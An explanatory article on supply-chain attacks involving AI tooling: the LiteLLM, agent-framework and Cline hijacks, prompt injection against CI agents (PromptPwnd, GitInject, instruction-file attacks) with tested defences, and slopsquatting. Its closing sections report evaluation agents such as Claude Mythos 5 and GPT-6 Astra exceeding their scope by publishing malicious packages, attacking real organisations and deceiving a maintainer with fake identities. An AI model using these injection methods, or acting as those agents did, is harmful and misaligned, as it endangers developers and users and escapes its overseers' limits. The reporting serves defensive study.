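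Hudson Rock started from the stolen data, which is better evidence of harm than a download. But a large company may own several domains, and its domain might appear in files stolen from a contractor. A company's link to the archive also does not show that anyone later broke into the company.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, gives a larger figure of 434,000 affected software pipelines. This figure is hard to reconcile with PyPI's 119,000 downloads and is of little use until someone explains it. Many pipelines might have shared a stored copy of the package, or the figure might include people who ran the altered Trivy or count individual pipeline runs.

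### Why attackers want AI gateways

LiteLLM is an AI gateway. A company's programs send it requests in one standard format, and it forwards each request to OpenAI, Anthropic or whichever provider the company has chosen. This saves developers from writing separate code for every provider and lets the company track spending in one place. But the gateway needs a key for each provider, and often access to the company's cloud accounts. An attacker who breaks into it may therefore find all of the keys, rather than the one that an ordinary program might hold.

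According to ITPro, Endor Labs sees the same reasoning in the group's other targets. Before LiteLLM, the group had attacked Trivy and Checkmarx's KICS, which checks server configurations for mistakes. All three run where companies keep valuable secrets. A security scanner is an especially good target because people run it on everything and expect it to read a lot of files.

People can also install a gateway library without choosing it, as a dependency of another package. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks, tool servers and other AI packages could have brought in the malicious version this way. By October, LiteLLM was being downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to the security company Socket.

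Attackers hijacked LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, releasing version 1.107.0 on PyPI with a new credential stealer. Like the one in 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites a count of about 49,000 downloads of the version, which was on PyPI for less than two hours. The stealer targeted the database table where LiteLLM stores the keys to its users' AI providers. It also looked for login files for coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

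Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could access. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, the thief runs models or sells access to them, and the victim gets the bill. Stolen AI keys are therefore worth money immediately, whereas a thief with a password to a company's test server still has to find something worth taking.

Between March and the October break-in, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It adopted trusted publishing, which replaces stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones, and required approval from an account tied to one laptop in its office. LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, as reported by The Vanguard USA, traces the break-in to a mistake on 27 May rather than to Trivy. Someone put a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for running agents in a public repository.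 The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform needed a token to propose code changes, but it could have used one with far fewer rights. With the owner's access, the attacker ran pipelines that stole the tokens of two engineers. The laptop rule would normally have stopped the attacker from releasing a package, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed it so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. With the two stolen tokens, the attacker could both start a release and approve it.

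The attacker also pointed the pipeline at a copy of the source code under the account Berri-AI, which differs from LiteLLM's real account, BerriAI, only by a hyphen. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malware. In March the attackers had bypassed the pipeline, so the bad versions had no matching build. The October attack left a build record, but it named the wrong repository.

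LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal server, where Claude Code sometimes caused them to appear. Some news articles still give this explanation. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that parts of its first updates were inaccurate or incomplete, and it treats the analysis of 23 October as the definitive account.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

Attackers also hijacked packages that large AI suppliers publish themselves. In May 2026, a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud put malware into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of the French AI company Mistral's official Python package. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub* (2026) describes code that ran on import and downloaded a file named after Hugging Face's Transformers library, presumably to look familiar to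 AI developers. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without using the package.

The same month, someone uploaded three malicious versions of a Microsoft package for the Azure cloud service within 35 minutes. According to StepSecurity, the attacker had stolen the publishing credentials and bypassed Microsoft's build pipeline. Microsoft confirmed the compromise.

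In November an attacker hijacked agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The attacker uploaded the malicious version 1.26.1 to PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz. PyPI quarantined that version after 31 minutes, which blocked the file but left the attacker able to publish. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

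Both versions used a startup file and relied on the framework's genuine core, so agents built with the framework kept working. The second version was harder to spot because the attacker restored a file that the first version had altered and moved the malicious code into a new file, whose name suggested a diagnostic tool.

TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual traffic. The estimate leaves out the second version's eight minutes and assumes that everybody took the newest release. If agent-framework's users behave like LiteLLM's, about half of them did not. The number is far below the 119,000 downloads in March mainly because far fewer people use agent-framework. At its usual rate, the package would have had only about 700 downloads even in the two and a half hours that PyPI took to quarantine LiteLLM. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each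 dependency, would have kept a project locked to version 1.26.0 on that version until somebody updated the file. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* is therefore too pessimistic when it claims that lock files would not have helped because the malware came from the real publisher.

The stealer collected stored secrets, including passwords from the settings of up to 300 other running processes, and then tried to obtain new ones. Cloud services increasingly use short-lived tokens instead of stored passwords. On Azure, a machine can have a "managed identity", which lets its programs request a token from a local service and use it to reach resources such as the company's files. Build services such as GitHub Actions offer a similar token that proves which pipeline requested it. A thief who copies the machine's disk finds no password there, but a malicious program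 running on the machine can request a token just as a legitimate one can. The agent-framework stealer requested several kinds, including tokens for the Azure service in which companies store their other secrets.

StepSecurity, quoted in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), cautions that the code only attempted these requests and nobody has confirmed that it received any tokens. If it did, changing every password afterwards would not have cancelled them. Victims also need to review what each machine and pipeline is allowed to request. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends giving builds credentials that expire within an hour and blocking connections to addresses the company has not approved. Blocking would probably have stopped this theft, because the malware sent everything to a public website for testing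 web requests, which few build machines need to contact.

Microsoft has not said how the attacker gained access. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private while it investigated and was taking steps to protect customers. Outside researchers suspect that someone took over an account with permission to publish, which would fit both the second upload and the theft in May, but Wiz called the root cause unconfirmed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reported on 22 November that there was still no explanation. The framework's source repository was still closed at the end of the month, and Microsoft could not say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

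## Prompt injection against AI agents in build pipelines

The Ultralytics attacker got in through commands hidden in a branch name. Programmers can prevent this by passing an outsider's text to the pipeline as plain data, so that the command line never interprets it. That precaution is not enough when the pipeline contains an AI agent, because the agent has to read the text to do its job and may follow instructions in it.

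Popular projects put agents in their pipelines because they receive more messages than their maintainers can answer. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a public bug report or request) or propose a change to the code. The agents label new issues, answer questions, summarise long discussions and review proposed changes. An agent works on a runner, like any other pipeline step. It needs a key for its model provider, usually holds a GitHub token as well, and can often run commands. It may therefore read a stranger's bug report before any maintainer does, while it has access to these secrets and can act on what it reads.

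*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found about 30,300 pipeline files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a ready-made step for running Claude. Another 2,200 referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's. Strangers probably can't trigger the AI step in many of these pipelines, because the Anthropic and OpenAI steps run by default only for people with permission to change the project.

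### PromptPwnd

On 4 December 2025, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered a report by the security company Aikido, which named the weakness PromptPwnd. A pipeline is vulnerable if it puts an outsider's text into an agent's prompt and gives the agent both secrets and tools that can reveal or misuse them. Underhill notes that PromptPwnd has no entry of its own in the public catalogue of software flaws. The fault is mostly in how each project sets up its agent, so no single update can fix it.

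Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, the Aikido report, describes a test on a private copy of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Google used an agent in that repository to sort issues. The pipeline stored each issue's title and text in variables, which is the standard protection against commands like those in the Ultralytics branch name, but it then copied them into the prompt. Aikido submitted a complaint about a broken login button with an instruction below it. The agent followed the instruction and wrote its own keys into the issue's text, where any visitor to a public project could have read them. The attack worked even though the agent could run only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido used test credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days.

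Aikido found the same pattern at at least five unnamed Fortune 500 companies. It had confirmed a way to exploit only some of the pipelines, and it sells a product that looks for such vulnerabilities. But Daelman identified a setting in Claude Code Action that lets any GitHub user start the agent, and warned that an attacker could almost always steal a powerful token from a project that used it. Within three weeks, a widely used project had turned the setting on.

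### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent for editors such as Visual Studio Code. Its makers had announced five million installs before they added a pipeline job on 21 December 2025 that used Claude to sort new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how a stranger could have used that job to take over Cline's releases.

The job copied each new issue's title into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and asked the agent to install a helper package before continuing. A package can include a script that runs during installation, so the code in Khan's package ran without the agent looking at it.

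This gave an attacker only limited access. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, states that the job could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code. The only secret an attacker could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. The tokens for publishing Cline were in a separate job that built a test release every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that jobs need not fetch them each time. Both jobs looked for their packages under the same label (Willison, 2026). A job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real packages, then save altered ones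 under their label. At about two in the morning, the release job would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code, which could then access the publishing tokens.

Those tokens gave the same publishing access as the ones for ordinary releases. Visual Studio Code's marketplace and its open-source counterpart, OpenVSX, issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline released its test and regular versions under the same publisher. On npm, the token was tied to a package, and Cline used the same package for both versions.

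Khan tested only the first step, and he used a copy of Cline's repository, not Cline itself. He tried the issue title with his own Anthropic key, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. He inferred the later steps from Cline's public pipeline files and his earlier research on caches, for which he had written a tool called Cacheract.

### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. He received a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

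Someone else had already found the flaw. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An account called glthub-actions, spelled with an L in place of the first "i", had opened the issue in Cline's real repository on 28 January. The issue's title closely followed those in Khan's test repository, which had been public. The account closed the issue after about five minutes and renamed it "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of a badly configured copy of his own tool.

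On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials. But it had deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that the team checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page did not show the exposed one.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent whose marketplace ClawHavoc had attacked a few weeks earlier. OpenClaw is legitimate software. StepSecurity noticed that someone had published the release by hand from an individual's account, without the usual provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a file. Plate (2026), of Endor Labs,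 concluded that Cline had set up a safer publishing process but the attacker had bypassed it with an old token that still worked.

The version was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. That is about normal, since AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an estimate of 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

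Bargury attributes the release to glthub-actions with high confidence. He thinks the account's owner is a bug hunter, because the release was harmless and because the account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic on 27 January, the day before it opened the issue in Cline's repository. He may well be right, but the evidence is circumstantial. An unknown person put a malicious title in Cline's repository, and someone later held a working npm token. The failed release jobs suggest that the title led to the theft of the token by the route Khan had described. Nobody has published a record of the token being taken, and the scripts that glthub-actions used are gone.

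Cline said the effect on users was low, which is fair for this release. But an attacker could have used the same token to send a password stealer to the same 4,000 machines, as happened to LiteLLM's users through a stolen token five weeks later. Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agent and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Any future agent there will have read access but will not be able to run commands.

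### A gap in Claude Code Action

Cline had given its agent more freedom than the task required. In June 2026 Microsoft described a flaw in Claude Code Action itself. The flaw could expose secrets even with Anthropic's protection switched on.

Anthropic had foreseen that an outsider might manipulate the agent into running a command, so when strangers could start the agent, its command-line tool ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which Anthropic had removed the secrets. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, as part of the main program. Linux makes a running program's settings available as a special file, and the main program's settings included the Anthropic key, so the agent could read the key by opening that file.

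The attack still required Claude to reveal the key, so Microsoft's researchers presented the request as a compliance review and told Claude to alter the key slightly before printing it. Claude complied, and the altered key also got past GitHub's secret scanner, which hides text that matches the format of known keys.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by making the file-reading tool refuse to open several of these special files. That closes the route Microsoft found, but the tool may still read secrets that a pipeline leaves elsewhere on disk.

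The researchers had started looking after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, the instructions were in a hidden comment, which GitHub does not display but an agent sees when it reads the raw text. In another, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to propose a change to a documentation site. If somebody had merged the change, an invisible image in it would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft thinks the attacker was practising, because the repository was a copy of a better-known project.

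### Eleven attacks in live repositories

Isbarov and colleagues tested several companies' agents with the same framework, also called GitInject. For each run, it creates a new public GitHub repository, installs an agent in its pipeline, submits the attacker's issue or proposed change, and lets GitHub run everything as it would for any other project. It then checks the result, for instance whether a token has appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. All the repositories and keys belonged to the researchers.

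They tried eleven attacks on five pipeline configurations, which they call workflows. Two workflows used Anthropic's agent, and one each used OpenAI's, Google's and Cline's. The study counts Cline as a fourth provider, although its agent ran on OpenAI's models. Some attacks stole credentials. Others made a reviewing agent overlook a security flaw, listed the owner's private repositories, or ran up the owner's bill with very long text. Not every attack suited every workflow. Of the 23 pairings that remained, 15 succeeded against at least one model. The researchers repeated each test five times and got the same outcome every time. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated highly severe.

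Most of the workflows were the vendors' published examples. For Google's, the researchers changed the event that starts the agent, which gave the agent access to the project's secrets when it handled a stranger's contribution. Google documents this option with a security warning. One of the thefts, that of the key for Google's Gemini models, is possible only in projects that use this option.

An attack that runs up the owner's bill worked on all four agents. The attacker submits a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks for a long reply. With Claude Opus 4.7, each submission cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred submissions would cost at most $111, which is a nuisance for most companies.

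### Instruction files in a proposed change

An attacker who proposes a change can put instructions in its description or in one of its files. Coding agents look for the project owners' instructions in a file with a particular name, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. To review a proposed change, the pipeline first assembles the project with the change included. If the attacker has added an instruction file, it is now where the agent expects to find the owners' file. The agent's software loads it before the review begins and presents it to the model as guidance from the owners, although nobody has accepted the change yet.

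Training a model to put its operators' instructions first does not help against attacks in an instruction file, because the model cannot tell that the file came from someone else. Seven of the nine models tested obeyed both attacks that arrived in an instruction file. Excluding the attack on the owner's bill, only three obeyed any instruction in a description or an issue.

The researchers confirmed the cause by putting the same request in a description and in an instruction file. A request for the Gemini key failed in a description with all three of Google's models, five times out of five, but succeeded every time in an instruction file. They also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tested the rewordings on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in an instruction file, and none worked in a description.

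One of these attacks needs neither a secret nor a command. The proposed change adds a security module that leaks information through the time it takes to compare secret codes. It also adds an instruction file with a note that a different team reviews such comparisons. Claude reported the weakness when the file was absent, but raised only minor points when it was present.

Two of these attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, in workflows the researchers wrote themselves. On Hugging Face, the agent revealed its token even when the request was only in the description. The researchers suspect that this agent treats both kinds of text alike but did not confirm it.

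Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused the instructions in both instruction-file attacks, while older models from the same companies had followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, followed them in both attacks, so a project cannot assume that its next model will be safer.

The refusals may also overstate how resistant the models are. All three Claude models in the study resisted every attempt to steal a token through an issue or a description. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 had run Khan's code every time because of an issue title, and Microsoft obtained a key from Claude with a compliance pretext. The study's requests may have been easier to recognise as theft than Khan's title, which mentioned no secret and asked only for an ordinary installation. The result could also be luck, since five failed attempts are, by the researchers' calculation, compatible with a true success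 rate of up to 43%.

### What simulated tests miss

Most research on prompt injection uses simulated tools. When the agent tries to run a command, the test program returns a prepared reply instead of running it. This is fast and safe, but the reply may differ from what a real runner would produce.

Isbarov and colleagues compared three such tests with their live results on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of these had succeeded on GitHub and 55 had failed. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed ten of the 14 successes (71.4%) and predicted success for eight attacks that had failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. Their predictions still matched the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because they predicted that every attack would fail, which was correct for the 55 failures.

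Many of the missed attacks depended on the GitHub token, which GitHub's pipelines leave in a settings file on the runner when they copy a project's code there. A manipulated agent that opens this file on a real runner finds the token. In a simulation the file does not exist, so the agent obeys the attacker but gets nothing, and the test records a failed attack. Simulations also count some attacks as successful that would fail in practice, because they lack the sandboxes and network blocks that would stop them.

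A model helping the researchers proposed an attack whose simulated result would have been misleading in this second way. An error message in a failed test was meant to make the agent move a release tag to unreviewed code, much as the tj-actions attackers had moved tags. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it as outsiders, the agent never started, because GitHub withholds a piece of information the workflow needs for changes from an outsider's copy of the project.

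The 71.4% figure is not a general error rate for simulations, because six of the ten test tasks were built around things that only a real runner has, and 14 successful attacks is a small sample. The paper presents the result as a gap in these three tools, which were not designed for pipelines. A simulation that included the settings file would have caught more attacks.

### What the countermeasures stop and what they cost

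The researchers then tried several defences on nine of the attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues. They also gave the protected agents five ordinary reviewing tasks to see what each defence broke.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Do not leave the GitHub token on the runner | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
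| Remove instruction files and other .md files before the review | 4 | 3 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| First three defences together | 4 | 2 |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

Keeping the token off the runner takes one line in the pipeline's settings and broke nothing, so every project can do it, whether or not it uses an agent. Restricting the tools blocked the thefts that needed a command, but could not stop an attack that aimed only to produce a misleading review. Removing the instruction files stopped the attacks that relied on them, but it also removes genuine documentation that many projects keep in files of the same type. This defence may not work for long, because Google's agent already loads custom commands from another kind of file and Anthropic's supports custom tools written as code. The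 researchers have not tested whether attackers could use these.

Accepting only trusted authors had the best result in the table, stopping every attack on its own with the loss of one task. All nine attacks came from outsiders, so any rule that excludes outsiders would have stopped them. Accepting only trusted authors would not help if a harmful instruction file were already in the project. A project that installed an agent to handle strangers' contributions would also lose most of the agent's benefit, and a test with five tasks cannot measure that loss.

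The researchers recommend combining the first three defences for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. Even with all three in place, one misleading description and the attack meant to run up the owner's bill still got through.

A maintainer can also approve each run before the agent starts. This stops any attack the maintainer notices, but it doesn't restrict the agent once it starts. To notice one, the maintainer would have to look through the proposed files first, including any instruction file, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

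### The rule against combining three capabilities

Microsoft recommends a more general rule, which it calls the Agents Rule of Two. An agent in a pipeline should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Isbarov and colleagues use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a similar combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

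The rule assumes that some malicious instructions will succeed and limits what the agent can then do, so it does not depend on detecting them. If an agent reads strangers' issues and can post replies but has no access to secrets, it cannot leak any. If it has secrets and can post but reads only what the maintainers write, strangers cannot give it instructions.

Taking away the agent's secrets is usually the least disruptive option, as the result for the GitHub token suggests, but it is hard to do completely because the agent needs a key to reach its model. In the workflow Microsoft tested, that key was on the same machine as the agent's tools. Taking away the power to act can be more disruptive than it seems. In the GitInject tests, an agent that could advise but not merge was still vulnerable to all nine attacks, partly because it could publish a stolen token in its advice. To follow the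 rule, such an agent would have to send its reviews somewhere the attacker could not read them, so honest contributors would no longer get quick answers.

A project also has to consider what its jobs share. If Cline's issue-sorting job had not held the Anthropic key, it would have satisfied the rule, with untrusted input and the power to act but no secrets. An attacker could still have reached the publishing tokens, because the job could write to a cache that the release job trusted. Khan advised keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing tokens, and publishing test versions under a separate name with tokens that cannot release the real product.

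The rule does not protect against a misleading review. An agent that reads a stranger's code and reports privately to the maintainers has only one of the three capabilities, or two if it also holds a key, yet an instruction file can still make it overlook a flaw. If the maintainers merge the change because the review was clean, the flaw reaches users in the next release. Isbarov and colleagues found no easy technical fix for this. A project that accepts outside contributions still needs a person to read the changes its agent has approved.

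## AI agents as installers, targets and attackers

Developers also run coding agents on their own computers, and these agents often choose and install the packages their code needs. The user may never have heard of those packages, and malware in one of them can make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that agents they were testing had attacked real software supply chains without being asked to.

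### Package names that models invent

A language model produces package names as it produces other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Unless it can look the name up, it may name a package that doesn't exist. The install command then usually fails harmlessly. But neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload, so an attacker may already have registered the invented name, in which case the command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. An agent that installs packages without asking makes it easier, because a person may never see the name.

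Attackers can collect such names by asking the same models thousands of programming questions, then register them for free. Churilov (2026) estimates in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that a survey as large as his would cost about $1,160.

His study repeats one that Spracklen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models released by mid-2024 and collected 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives their overall rate of nonexistent packages as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

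In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek's open model did as well as the commercial ones. Churilov first published rates about a quarter higher, mainly because he had counted some correct code as errors. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it, as with the image package Pillow, which is imported as "PIL".

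The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Four of the names are unavailable because they are in a section of npm reserved for one organisation, and PyPI told Churilov that only 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list could be registered.

Little abuse has been confirmed so far. Churilov accidentally left his list of shared names online for six months, then compared those names with others he had never published. Somebody had registered about 1% of each group, 25 names in all, though the comparison was too small to detect a modest effect of publication. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had carried malware before the study. None of this shows that an attacker chose a name because a model had invented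 it. Many invented names are one character away from a real package's name, and criminals register misspellings anyway.

Churilov's rates cover only package names that models invent themselves. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes these from "induced" errors, in which the user asks for a package that does not exist and the model goes along with it. Models are much worse at avoiding induced errors. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models accepted one request for a non-existent npm package. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with an install command, a list of options and a security tip. The model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed another non-existent package to Microsoft, which would have given the user a reason not to check. A developer who copied a wrong name from an old tutorial could get a similar response.

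Smaller models also invent more package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python packages across eight models, some with under two billion parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation reduced this rate to 11.5%.

An agent could check that a package exists before installing it, but that doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small models running on users' own computers already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. A company is better protected if it lets agents install only packages that somebody has approved.

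### Malware that uses the victim's own agent

In July 2025 an outsider added malicious code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon distributed the code in version 1.84.0. The extension had been installed nearly a million times. The code was meant to start the assistant with an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

Amazon confirmed that the attacker had used a GitHub token with excessive rights in the extension's build settings. It said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems had been changed. It replaced the credentials and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had deliberately broken the code and that their aim was to embarrass Amazon over its security, but Amazon confirmed only that the code did not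 work.

The next attack of this kind succeeded. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that builds large JavaScript projects and had several million downloads a week. During installation, the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts switched off and asked it to search the computer for files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted what it had collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

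Nx's developers confirmed that the attackers had stolen their npm publishing token. Nx's build pipeline had run commands hidden in the title of a proposed change, much as the Ultralytics pipeline had run commands from a branch name.

Because an AI assistant did the search, the attackers didn't need to write a program that recognised every kind of valuable file. The search also came from software that the user had installed and trusted. But the assistant might refuse to search, so the malware also used ordinary code to collect GitHub and npm tokens, which it could steal even from users without an AI assistant.

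### Instruction files that developers share

An attacker can also reach a coding agent without malware, through the instruction files the agent reads at the start of a project. In the GitInject tests, the attacker put such a file in a proposed change. Developers working on their own computers often add these files themselves, because people share good ones for particular programming languages or types of project. One collection for the code editor Cursor has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. The files can be long, and a developer may copy one without reading all of it.

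Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested how AI coding agents respond when someone has tampered with a shared file. Their program, AIShellJack, added 314 malicious instructions to shared files, placed the files in real projects, and gave ordinary programming tasks to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The instructions covered 70 known attack techniques, from examining the computer to stealing passwords. The researchers removed words such as "steal" and presented each command as a debugging step. Depending on the editor and model, the agents carried out 41% to 84% of the attacks.

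The researchers had allowed the editors to run commands without asking, as many developers do. They used 2025 models, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may refuse more often, as two did in the GitInject tests. Some of the commands were harmless on their own, such as one that lists the computer's settings, so running them is weaker evidence of failure than sending a password to a stranger. The study does not measure how many shared files contain such instructions. Reading a file before adding it to a project would expose most instructions like these, since the researchers disguised them only through their wording.

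### A package that Claude published

In the JFrog case, an agent built and uploaded malicious models, apparently at somebody's request. The agents that Anthropic and the British institute were testing had not been asked to do this. They were trying to solve capture-the-flag security exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. The search found that Claude had broken into three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's set-up instructions, which named an unregistered Python package. It published a malicious package on PyPI under that name, expecting the company's computers to install it. Slopsquatters also exploit unregistered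 package names, but here the name came from the exercise.

Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the exercise. The package was on the real PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One system belonged to a security company that installs new packages to look for malware. The package stole that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's network.

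Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the model had false information. But it says the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed.

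### False identities and a real maintainer

The second case came from *Incident Report* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August. AISI had run one exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

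In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When somebody questioned the change in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also used prompt injection to try to get the maintainers' AI coding tools to run the code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the agent relied mainly on deceiving people, whereas the agents in Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents had attacked computer systems.

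Fake accounts had also pressed the maintainer of xz-utils, but Jia Tan had spent years earning the right to publish releases and could release the malicious code directly. Mythos 5 had no such record and needed a maintainer's approval. AISI dates all the unauthorised activity to four days in July. The xz-utils code would have given its author access to servers around the world, while Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise.

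AISI could also read the agent's reasoning and reconstruct what it had done, which nobody has been able to do for Jia Tan. Maintainers of a project under attack would not have those records and would see only an unfamiliar contributor and some supportive comments. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. An agent can also try many projects at once, which would have been hard for Jia Tan, who spent years winning over one maintainer.

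### How often models do this in simulations

AISI then built a test of whether other models would behave the same way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each a difficult exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. Another AI model simulated the computers and the maintainers, so nothing reached a real system. The hacking filters were off again.

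Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. They might have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account. In some runs, Astra submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, as Jia Tan had done on a larger scale.

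The original instructions listed the networks that Astra could attack, and the internet was not among them. The researchers added a sentence to the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often, stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without the added sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs of these scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, to proceed using its best judgement, and it took this as approval in 44% of runs. Developers who leave agents running unattended often use similar automatic replies.

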